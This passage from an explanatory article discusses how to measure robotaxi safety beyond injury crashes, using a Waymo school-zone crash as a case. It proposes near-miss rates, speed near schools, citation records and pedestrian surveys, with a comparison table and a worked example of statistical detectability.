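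Waymo's car wasn't necessarily going too fast. Many human drivers might have passed the school at 17 mph or more, and a car that crawled past every parked vehicle would be barely usable. To judge the car's speed as it approached, investigators could measure how fast careful drivers pass the same queue at drop-off time and start the comparison several seconds earlier. If those drivers slow to 12 mph, the planner's objective probably gives too little weight to people the car can't yet see. By Waymo's account, the car detected the girl immediately, so better perception would have made little difference. The NTSB's investigation was still open in March 2026.

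### Measures that could fill the gaps

Much of the missing information already exists, but it is scattered among companies, police, schools and researchers.

| Measure | What it would add | Who collects the data |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses and sudden braking by others | Danger without injury | Companies, from the cars' sensors |
| Speed past schools, crosswalks and parked vehicles | Caution before a danger appears | Companies; NHTSA can request it in an investigation |
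| Citations and camera recordings | Illegal driving without a crash | Police and some school districts |
| Surveys of pedestrians and cyclists | Fear, confusion and avoided streets | Mostly researchers, in experiments |

Near-miss rates, which researchers call conflict rates, would show a change in safety much sooner than injury rates do. Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes work out to one per 39 million miles. If a software update doubled that rate, Waymo would expect two crashes instead of one over the next 39 million miles, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If near misses happened once every 10,000 miles, doubling their rate would raise the expected count over a million miles from 100 to 200, which would be obvious.

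Waymo published similar data in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which included minor collisions and collisions that occurred only in simulation, from 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board. Waymo said this distance was enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor events, and that it used those rates to track its long-term progress. Companies would need to agree on what counts as a near miss, such as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, and let an outside body check the data. Otherwise each company could choose the threshold that makes its own record look best.

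Citation counts depend on whether anyone records the violations. Cameras on Austin's school buses record illegal passes, and the district reports them to the police. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented violations by driverless cars. The cars may have driven better there, or nobody may have recorded their violations. Publishing the share of bus encounters that a camera covered would help distinguish between these explanations.

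Of these measures, only surveys would capture how people feel about the cars. No company or regulator appears to publish regular surveys of people who walk or cycle near robotaxis. A city's transport department could run them better than a taxi company, because it can interview people at home as well as on the street, including those who now avoid the cars.
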